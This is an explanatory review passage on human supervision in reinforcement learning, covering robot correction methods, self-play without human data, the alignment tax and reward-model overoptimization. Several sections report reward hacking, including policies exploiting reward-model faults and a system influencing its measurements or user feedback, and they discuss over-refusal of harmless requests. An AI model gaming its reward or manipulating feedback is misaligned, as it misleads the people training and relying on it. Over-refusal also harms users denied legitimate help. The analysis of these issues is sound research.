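Researchers often develop these methods with simulated supervisors, because sessions with real people are slow. A typical simulated supervisor steps in as soon as the robot chooses a poor action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real people do the same. Eight participants with experience of controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. They controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs.

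The researchers trained a separate policy and critic for each task as a reference. By this measure, people took over when the robot arm had recently stopped getting closer to success or had begun to get further from it, even though its individual actions at the time were no worse than usual.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated supervisor that usually steps in when progress over the last nine steps is too low. In data they had held back, it picked out 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a supervisor that reacts to single poor actions. It also raised many false alarms, since people had intervened at only 17.5% of the steps it picked. Stalled progress therefore predicts when people intervene better than single poor actions do, but it leaves much of their timing unexplained.

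The corrections themselves were often poor. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, discounting makes a situation's value a measure of its distance from the goal. With γ at 0.99, a value of 0.90 means about 10 steps and 0.74 about 30. Teegavarapu and colleagues used this relation to turn the reference critic's estimates into steps. For each action, they divided the number of steps left by the number left after the best action:

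$$\text{suboptimality}=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

The average was 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections. One likely reason for the difference is that a person who takes over has to start from whatever awkward position the arm is in. In 30% of takeovers, the person moved the arm further from the goal. Still, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. The exact ratios are uncertain because the reference critic is itself a trained network, but corrections were worse than demonstrations for every participant.

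Even a good correction may not suit the policy being trained. In the situations where people had intervened, the finished policies often chose actions that differed from the people's and had higher estimated values. For example, a person may grasp an object from the left while the policy is learning to grasp it from the right. If the policy also has to copy the person, it may take a path between the two and drive the gripper straight into the object.

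### Why a bonus for corrections needs two critics

These findings led Teegavarapu and colleagues to treat corrections as hints. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward at each step a person controls. With a single critic, the bonus would reward the robot for getting into trouble.

Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 0.1 for each step a person steers it and 1 for finishing the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the robot gets stuck and a person steers it for ten steps, the discounted bonuses add up to about 0.96. The critic's ordinary updates carry this value back to the action that got the robot stuck. A robot that gets stuck and then finishes with help would score nearly twice as much as one that finishes alone.

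Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics. The *task critic* learns from the task reward alone, and the *optimistic critic* also gets the bonus b when a person is in control:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{task critic:}&\quad r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\\
\text{optimistic critic:}&\quad r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')
\end{aligned}$$

Both critics use the task critic's estimate of future reward, which contains no bonuses. The policy follows the optimistic critic, so it slightly favours the person's actions, but the bonus doesn't raise the value of the action that led to the takeover. In a simple test on a 20 × 20 grid, a learner with one critic got stuck, while a learner with two reached the goal. On simulated arm tasks, larger bonuses made the single-critic version worse, but with two critics, success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

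The bonus also fades on its own, because training draws evenly on all the stored steps. If people control 1,000 of the first 4,000 steps, a quarter of the training examples carry a bonus, but that share falls to 5% if nobody intervenes in the next 16,000 steps. Some human influence remains because Q-OIL also pushes the policy weakly towards copying the corrections, with a fixed weight.

One person supervised a real robot arm as it learned to drop a pen into a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that Q-OIL had 10–50% higher success than competing methods and required almost 30% less human effort. In another test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with Q-OIL and in none with the best competing method. A person took over 17 times during training with Q-OIL, compared with 36 times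 with the competing method.

HIL-SERL did badly in these comparisons, partly because training was short. The real arm had at most 10,000 steps per task, which would take about 16 minutes at the pace of Lin and colleagues' robot. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained for at least an hour. Q-OIL therefore seems to learn faster at the start, but the tests don't show which method would be ahead after two hours. Its advantage also depends on how good the supervisor's corrections are. In simulation, most methods learned quickly from perfect corrections, and Q-OIL was furthest ahead when the corrections were worst.

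Other groups are also moving away from plain copying. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the critic's estimates around the actions people demonstrate, and its tests include precision assembly and handling soft objects.

### What it costs to watch

Correcting a robot keeps supervisors busy, and they tire over long sessions. When Lin and colleagues trained a robot on five tasks with HIL-SERL, people controlled the arm for 54% of the steps on average, and for 77% when the robot was learning to fold a towel.

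One remedy is for the robot to ask for help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method that asks for a correction only when progress has stalled or reversed. It has a limited budget of questions and must wait after each one. In a simulation, a robot arm trained with SPARQ learned to pick up a cube every time, using 13.2% of the budget. Asking at every opportunity achieved the same success rate but used 26.6% of the budget, while training without help led to a 61% success rate.

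But asking at random did just as well, using 12.6% of the budget. Muraleedharan and J H explain that the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at any time. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can manage with half the help, but not that it should ask when its progress stalls. The answers to the learner's questions also came from a program.

Liu and colleagues removed the supervisor instead. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the arm's position with a section of one recorded demonstration that moves forward during the attempt. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the section, the system guides it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The table shows the minutes of training each system needed before the robot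 succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL, with a supervisor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 | 6 |
| Insert a plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hang up correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Open a drawer | 45 | 45 |

The automatic system matched or beat the human supervisor on every task except the USB connector. But every attempt in these tests started from the same position, which suits a method that relies on one recorded path. Lin and colleagues tried AutoSERL on five tasks of their own, and it succeeded in 74% of attempts, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL. People also had to control the arm for 14% of the training steps. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper missed it, and AutoSERL guided the empty gripper back to the recorded path instead of trying again.

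*UniIntervene++*, Lin and colleagues' system, learns which kind of help to use. At each decision point it can leave the policy in control, steer the arm towards a demonstrated path, or run a movement program written for the task. This program estimates where the objects are, so it can reopen the gripper and grasp again. The system's reward is the task reward minus a small penalty for using help, which encourages it to hand back control as the policy improves.

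The robot succeeded in 269 of 300 test attempts, compared with 251 for HIL-SERL, after 29 to 131 minutes of training per task. People controlled the arm for only 0.77% of the training steps, but automatic assistance controlled it for about 55%. When the researchers removed the movement program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Much of the human work had therefore moved from steering the robot to writing the program.

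A person was also available to override the arm for safety. Steering for 0.77% of an hour of training amounts to 28 seconds, but if the person has to keep watching the arm, the session still takes an hour of their attention.

### When to help, and when to stop

Before any of these robot systems existed, researchers had evidence for helping early in training. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, recruited ten volunteers to advise learning programs, including one that played a small version of Pac-Man. One run of 30,000 games took 1 to 1.5 hours, and the volunteers commented on about 1% of the moves. Advice early in training was far more effective than advice spread over the whole run or saved for the end. However, the experiment favoured early advice by steadily giving advice less weight as training went on.

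Robot experiments give a clearer reason to stop helping. When Liu and colleagues left AutoSERL's guidance on throughout training, success at opening the drawer peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. The robot came to rely on the corrections, and the system sometimes misclassified small, careful movements as a stall. Results were better when guidance ended once the robot had succeeded with fewer than ten interventions. A policy that learns on its own can also improve on what people showed it. On the plug task, the trained policy took 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration.

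A robot that succeeds with a supervisor may fail alone, so deciding when to stop requires letting it try without help. *UniIntervene++* regularly leaves the policy in control for a short stretch and checks whether the arm keeps moving along the demonstrated path. The stretches get longer after several good results and shorter if the arm strays. As success on the ring task rose from zero to 88%, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

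Giving more advice can't make up for advice that is often wrong. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a program had to balance a pole by moving a cart left or right. Simulated advice that was right 80% of the time sped up learning even when it covered only 1% of the moves. When the advice covered every move but was right only half the time, the program learned much worse than it did with no advice.

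An adviser can also be less helpful if it accepts only one solution. In Pac-Man, the volunteers were better teachers than a simulated adviser that used a perfect strategy. The simulated adviser marked down every move that didn't fit that strategy, including moves that would have won the game another way, while the volunteers accepted several good approaches.

This evidence favours having an operator step in early in training, when an attempt stalls. The operator should then let the robot practise alone and test it without intervening before booking another session. If the robot already succeeds on its own, further corrections take up the operator's time and may steer the policy away from a solution better than the operator's own.

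## Do systems go further without human examples?

A robot can become better at a task than the person who taught it, but whether systems go further with no human examples at all varies by task. In the board game Go, a program trained without human games beat the strongest programs that had learned from them. In the video game StarCraft II, however, a program trained without human games was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. The difference depends largely on two conditions. An automatic check must easily and reliably distinguish good results from bad ones, and the learner must be able to find good results by itself.

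### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for doing without human knowledge comes from a pioneer of RL, Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. It rests on four observations about 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers have often tried to build human knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
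4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made. In 1997, for example, a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

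Sutton thinks the underlying cause is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose its price halves every two years, and a hand-written rule lets a program play equally well with a tenth of the computation. In less than seven years, a program without the rule can have ten times as much computation for the same money. But the program with the rule can also be given more computation, and it will stay ahead if it uses it equally well. The argument therefore depends on the third observation. Sutton explains that observation by arguing that human knowledge tends to complicate a method, so the method gains less from extra computation. He adds that researchers become attached to their approach and have less time for the alternative.

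Human examples differ somewhat from hand-written rules because a learner can use more of them as computers get faster. Sutton credits learning from huge training sets with part of the progress in speech recognition. His essay gives good reasons to distrust hand-written rules about how to play Go, but it doesn't settle whether a Go program should study human games.

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed the structure that lets image-recognition networks find an object anywhere in a photograph. Learning to do this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the training procedure and label the images. Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity, and warned that computer chips were no longer improving as fast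 as they used to.

Sutton had already accepted some built-in structure in image recognition, so he and Brooks disagree mainly about how much is worth having. Brooks is right that human work remains, but the kind of work affects how fast AI develops. People can design a network once and use it for many tasks, whereas a collection of expert Go games is useful for little besides Go.

### Learning Go without human games

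DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

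AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes the board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. This search usually finds a better move than the network's own choice. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. The search has the same role as the human expert in DAgger, but it improves as the network does.

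Go meets both conditions for learning without examples. A computer can score a finished game without error, using almost no computation. The program also receives useful rewards from the start, because even when two beginners play at random, one of them wins. Its opponent improves as it does, so the games stay evenly matched.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero outperformed the version of AlphaGo that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version 100 games to 0. Two people playing non-stop, at an hour per game, would need about 560 years to play that many training games.

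AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the match doesn't show how much the human games had limited the older program. Silver and colleagues tested the networks separately on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Two changes to the network's design each added roughly 600 points.

A fairer test used the same network design for both kinds of training. One network learned to predict expert moves from a database of human games and got 60.4% of them right. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting the moves and winners of professional games, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

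This comparison still leaves out systems that combine human games with self-play. The closest example is AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games, beat it 89–11. The result shows that human games weren't needed to reach this level. It is weaker evidence that they did harm, because the hand-designed features may also have held Master back.

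The self-taught program rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders only late in training, although beginners study these long capturing sequences early. A human teacher would probably have saved it time on ladders, but might also have discouraged the new corner sequences.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that people still supplied. The program had the complete rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a game. Its network had a grid structure to match the board, and its training treated rotated and reflected positions as equivalent. This supports Brooks's point about design, though the list is very short compared with what a professional knows about Go.

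### Where self-play got stuck

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from around 10^26 possibilities. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that became better than 99.8% of ranked human players. AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded human games before playing against copies of itself.

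As in Go, a computer can tell immediately who has won, and one of two evenly matched beginners will often win. The difficulty is finding a better strategy. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground troops. Building aircraft takes a long series of correct decisions, and using them badly is worse than continuing with ground troops. Random exploration rarely completes the series, and each partial attempt makes the program more likely to lose, so it keeps improving its ground attacks and never learns what aircraft could do.

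Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of using the human games in a simplified setup with one map, one of the game's three races, and at most 10 billion training steps. The Elo ratings are measured from a baseline of 0 for a program that never acts.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---:|
| None | 149 |
| Copying only, without RL | 936 |
| Copying, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for moving away from the copied policy | 1,400 |
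| The same, plus rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

The program without human games would be expected to win fewer than one in five games against the game's own "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. RL after copying human games added only 84 points. Most of the gain beyond copying came from continuing to use human games during RL, which kept the program trying a wide range of strategies.

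Learning from human examples didn't limit AlphaStar to the level of the people it copied. The copying policy alone ranked above 84% of players, and reinforcement learning then took AlphaStar close to the top. The experiment ended after a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't rule out self-play succeeding without human games. With better exploration or far more computation, a program might eventually learn to use aircraft by itself. A developer who wants a strong program this year would still be better off collecting recordings of human games.

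### A language model without human examples of reasoning

DeepSeek tried a similar experiment with a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1, trained from the same pretrained model. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL. As with R1, automatic checks provided the reward, and part of it was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The researchers gave R1-Zero no examples of how to reason because they suspected that human solutions would limit its exploration. Human solutions often leave out the steps where people check their work or reconsider an approach.

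For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method, called GRPO, compares the reward r_i for each answer with the average for the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an A_i of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its A_i is about 3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

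The pretrained model was good enough to avoid this dead end on many problems. At the start of RL, it solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. At that success rate, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including at least one right answer. The rate varies between problems, so the hardest ones would still have produced only failures. After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero solved 77.9%. Its answers had become much longer, and it had begun to check its work and try alternative approaches.

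R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The rewards required only a correct answer in the right format, so training did not reward clear reasoning. The model was weak at writing and general questions too.

To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the pretrained model on a few thousand examples, with most of the reasoning taken from R1-Zero. The researchers kept answers that were correct and readable. People rewrote some in a more natural style, and a language model rewrote others the same way before people checked them again. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the exact composition of this set is unknown. R1 then went through RL, further fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a second round of RL. The table gives scores in percent.

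| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the initial examples | R1 after the first RL round | Finished R1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

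The initial examples greatly improved how well the model followed instructions, but left it much worse than R1-Zero at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes this to the small size of the set. RL then closed most of the gap. The finished R1 was slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and much better at programming and general requests. It was worse on the science test and on a Chinese mathematics competition, where it scored 78.8% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%. The scores don't show whether the human style of reasoning caused R1's lower results on these two tests, because its training differed from R1-Zero's in several other ways.

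A few thousand examples were enough to pass on much of what R1-Zero had learned from millions of attempts. Training on them took the same pretrained model most of the way from 15.6% to R1-Zero's score on AIME. Once a system has found good solutions by trial and error, developers can teach them to the next model without repeating the search.

DeepSeek dealt with language mixing mainly by adding a reward for using the right language, which slightly reduced performance. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) therefore raises the possibility of letting a model reason in any language and translating the result for the user. That might avoid the loss, but the original reasoning would be harder for people to check.

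### Does RL teach new reasoning?

Only the RL stage of R1-Zero's training excluded human examples of reasoning. Its pretraining had used 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code, and some pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek attributes the result partly to this material, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions from which RL could select the best. A program that started by producing random text would have had almost no chance of solving an AIME problem.

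Researchers disagree about whether RL adds anything to this stock of solutions. A common test gives a model k attempts at a problem and counts it as solved if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After RL, it solves 80 of them every time but no longer uses the approach that sometimes worked on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 80 problems and the original solves about five. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 80, but the original solves about 99. In this example, RL makes the model far more reliable but reduces the range of problems it can solve when given many attempts.

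In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The RL-trained models did better with only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. The researchers concluded that the RL methods they tested mostly made models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, could help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

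One objection is that a model given many attempts has more chances to guess the right answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. But Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found similar results in programming, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass the tests.

*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, reached a different conclusion. The researchers trained a small model for longer, over 2,000 steps, on a wider range of tasks, and took measures to keep it trying different approaches. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the original had been weakest. However, the original had already learned from R1's worked solutions, so this experiment also built on earlier examples.

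Failing at every attempt also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, a test with 256 attempts will miss this ability about 97% of the time. The two results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Short training on familiar problems may mainly make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while longer training on varied tasks can combine small improvements into solutions that the original model would almost never have found.

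The first kind of progress is also valuable to someone who wants a usable system, because a model that succeeds in 80% of attempts saves people from sorting through dozens of wrong answers. The dispute matters more for predicting whether RL can take a model beyond what people have written down. RL clearly took Go programs beyond human knowledge, but those programs can get a useful reward from every game.

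### Learning from experience

David Silver, who helped lead the AlphaGo Zero project, and Sutton extended the argument to AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect learning from human data to bring diminishing returns, especially in mathematics, programming and science, because the data does not contain discoveries that people have not yet made. They argue that future systems should act in the world over long periods and learn from the consequences. A health assistant might learn from a user's sleep and heart rate, and a science assistant from the results of experiments.

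One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements in a language a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through RL. This supports their claim that experience can provide far more data than people can, but it also shows how useful a modest number of human examples can be at the beginning.

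Silver and Sutton would still let people help choose the goal. A user could say they want to get fitter, and the system would learn from their feedback which measurements to improve. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that such a system might learn to influence the measurements or the user's feedback instead of helping. The objection applies to capability as well as safety, because a system that earns rewards without doing its job stops learning to do that job.

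Experience in the real world also takes time. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. If a health assistant had to wait one night to see how each piece of advice affected a user's sleep, it would need 10,000 users and 490 nights to collect as many results. A simulation would be faster, but someone would have to make it accurate enough for the lessons to apply to real users.

### When human examples stop paying off

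The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for Sutton's lesson to apply. A rough calculation helps to answer this. Suppose a learner needs n successful attempts to learn from, and each attempt costs c to make and check. Human examples raise the chance of success from p to q. They save

$$n\,c\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{q}\right)$$

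In an invented example, a learner needs 1,000 successes and each attempt costs one cent. If human examples raise its success rate from 10% to 50%, they save 8,000 attempts, or $80, which would hardly pay for a morning of an expert's time. If the learner instead starts with one success in 100,000 attempts, raising the rate to 50% saves about $1 million. Examples are also worthwhile when success is common but testing is expensive. At $10 per attempt, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% saves $80,000.

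The calculation treats every success as equally useful. That is true of the combination lock but not of StarCraft, where a program can win games with a poor strategy and still have almost no chance of finding a better one. For tasks like StarCraft, p should be the chance of finding an improvement, which can fall sharply once the program has found the easy improvements.

DeepSeek limited its use of RL on tasks where checking answers was slow or unreliable. Software engineering tasks took so long to evaluate that the company used little large-scale RL on them, and R1 was not much better at them than the earlier V3 model. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its RL data because their correctness was hard to determine. For writing and similar tasks, it had people prepare examples and limited RL to a few hundred steps, because longer training against a learned reward model led the policy to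 exploit the reward model's faults.

If a learner rarely succeeds, even a small error rate in the check that rewards its answers can mislead it. Suppose the check accepts every right answer but also 2% of wrong ones. If half of 10,000 answers are right, about 98% of the accepted answers are right. If only 1% are right, the check accepts 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong. Good human examples can therefore make an imperfect check more useful, because the learner starts with a higher share of right answers. They don't prevent the learner from later finding wrong answers that pass, so people still have to inspect samples and repair the check as training continues.

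## Does training a model to behave well make it less able?

Developers train models to follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers call the drawbacks of this training the *alignment tax*. The term covers three effects, which need to be measured separately. The model may score lower on tests of ability, and its training may take more time and money. It may also refuse or dodge requests it could easily have handled, which makes it less useful even though its skills are intact.

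### The points GPT-3 lost

After OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, people preferred the new model's answers, but Ouyang and colleagues found that it scored lower on several public tests. The table shows results for the largest model when each prompt included a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
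| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the team's remedy. During RL, they kept training the model on some of the kind of text it had learned from in pretraining. In simplified form, training then maximised

$$\text{reward}-\beta\times\text{drift}+\gamma\times\text{fit to pretraining text}$$

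Drift is how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had before RL, and β and γ set the weight of each term. The drift penalty alone did not keep the test scores from falling. In a small model, even raising β to 100 times its usual value did not restore them, and it sharply reduced the reward.

Mixing in old text recovered little of the loss on DROP. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the RLHF model 13.1 and the RLHF model with mixing 15.2. A model trained only on people's example answers scored 15.8, so RL was not the only cause of the loss.

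The remedy also doubled the time that RL took. In early tests, models trained with a larger share of pretraining text got better ratings, but training took several times as long. RL still took little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues worried more about lost ability, because it gives people a reason to use a more capable model that doesn't behave as intended.

### Do larger models lose less?

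Anthropic's early experiments suggested that the tax might disappear as models grew. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest interventions did not harm the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then applied RLHF to models of several sizes and averaged their scores on seven tests.

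The small models got worse after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on questions asked without solved examples and did as well as before on questions asked with them. RLHF also made models that had already trained on code better at programming. Bai and colleagues think larger models are better at learning new things without forgetting old ones. They add that all the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have been a poor fit for the small models.

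Size can't be the whole explanation, since the GPT-3 model that lost so many points had 175 billion parameters. Its training also differed from Anthropic's in several ways, including an added stage of fine-tuning on human-written answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later comparison by Lin and colleagues (not the robotics team), who again found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the parameters of several versions of a model.

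### The safety tax on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, examined the same question in s1.1-32B, a model that had already learned to reason at length before answering. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals as the answers, going through the set five times. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, the same short piece of reasoning came before every refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. The table gives, in percent, the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and the share of 1,000 other harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

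| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training with DirectRefusal took only ten minutes on eight processors, and training with SafeChain took about 15. But DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it learned to reason.

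Two other reasoning models also lost accuracy. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost one point on a science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost eight points, and its harmful answers didn't fall.

These numbers probably overstate how much ability a careful developer's model would lose. The safety training contained no ordinary reasoning problems, although InstructGPT had shown that mixing in earlier training material helps preserve ability. Training on a thousand copies of the same short thought may also teach a model to think briefly about everything. In addition, a model that refused every question would get a perfect score on the harm measure. One of the questions Huang and colleagues use to illustrate harmful answers is a request for a Spanish swear word, which a language learner might reasonably want to know.

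Later work supports this more hopeful reading. Huang and colleagues had guessed that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this by rewriting the examples to fit the model. Reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than with plain fine-tuning in one comparison and 21.2% higher in another. Models also lost more accuracy the less the examples resembled their own output.

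*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts a safety tax only when a model's reasoning score drops below its own earlier score. To avoid such a drop, its method teaches the model to reason about safety, selects moderately difficult training examples, and then uses RL with several automatically checked rewards. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and ranks three reasoning models as the safest. This shows that a model can be both safe and good at reasoning, but not how much safety training affected its reasoning, because the comparison includes no versions of the models without that training.

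### When a higher reward means a worse answer

RLHF is meant to produce answers that people prefer, but past a certain point it can also make answers worse, because the model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where that point lies. This would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers for a small model's score, which they call the *proxy* reward, and checked them against the large model's score, the *gold* reward.

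The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If d is the square root of the drift, the gold reward follows

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{best-of-}n:&\quad R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\\
\text{RL}:&\quad R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)
\end{aligned}$$

In these formulas, α sets the gain and β sets how fast it turns into a loss (this β is not the earlier penalty weight). For best-of-n, the drift is log n − (n−1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best of 16 answers has a gold reward of 0.90, and the best of 150 reaches the peak of 1.00. The best of 60,000 has a gold reward of only 0.66, though it takes 400 times as much computation as the best of 150. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and the fitted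 formula correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

The fall in true quality must have some cause beyond random errors in the proxy, such as answers so unlike the training examples that the reward model badly misjudges them. If random errors and true quality varied equally, and both followed a bell curve, two extra points of proxy reward would bring one point of true quality on average. Progress would be slower than it looked, but it would never reverse.

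More human feedback moves the peak further out. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models did hardly better than chance, and above that they all improved with more data. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

New comparisons help most when they cover the system's latest answers. Bai and colleagues collected new ones about once a week and retrained both the reward model and the assistant. In a controlled test, they kept the total number of comparisons the same but took two-thirds of them from improved versions of the assistant, and people clearly preferred the resulting model. In this case, regular human intervention kept training useful for longer.

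The drift penalty is a cruder safeguard. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the model had drifted, with or without a penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. InstructGPT got poor ratings both with no penalty and with a very strong one, and did best with a weak one. The two findings are compatible if the penalty's main use is to keep a run of fixed length from going past the point where the gold reward peaks. A developer who checks quality during training could stop at the peak and save the remaining computation.

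Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for RL fits these methods well too. The paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward, so this evidence also comes from a machine judge.

### Why models learn to refuse too much

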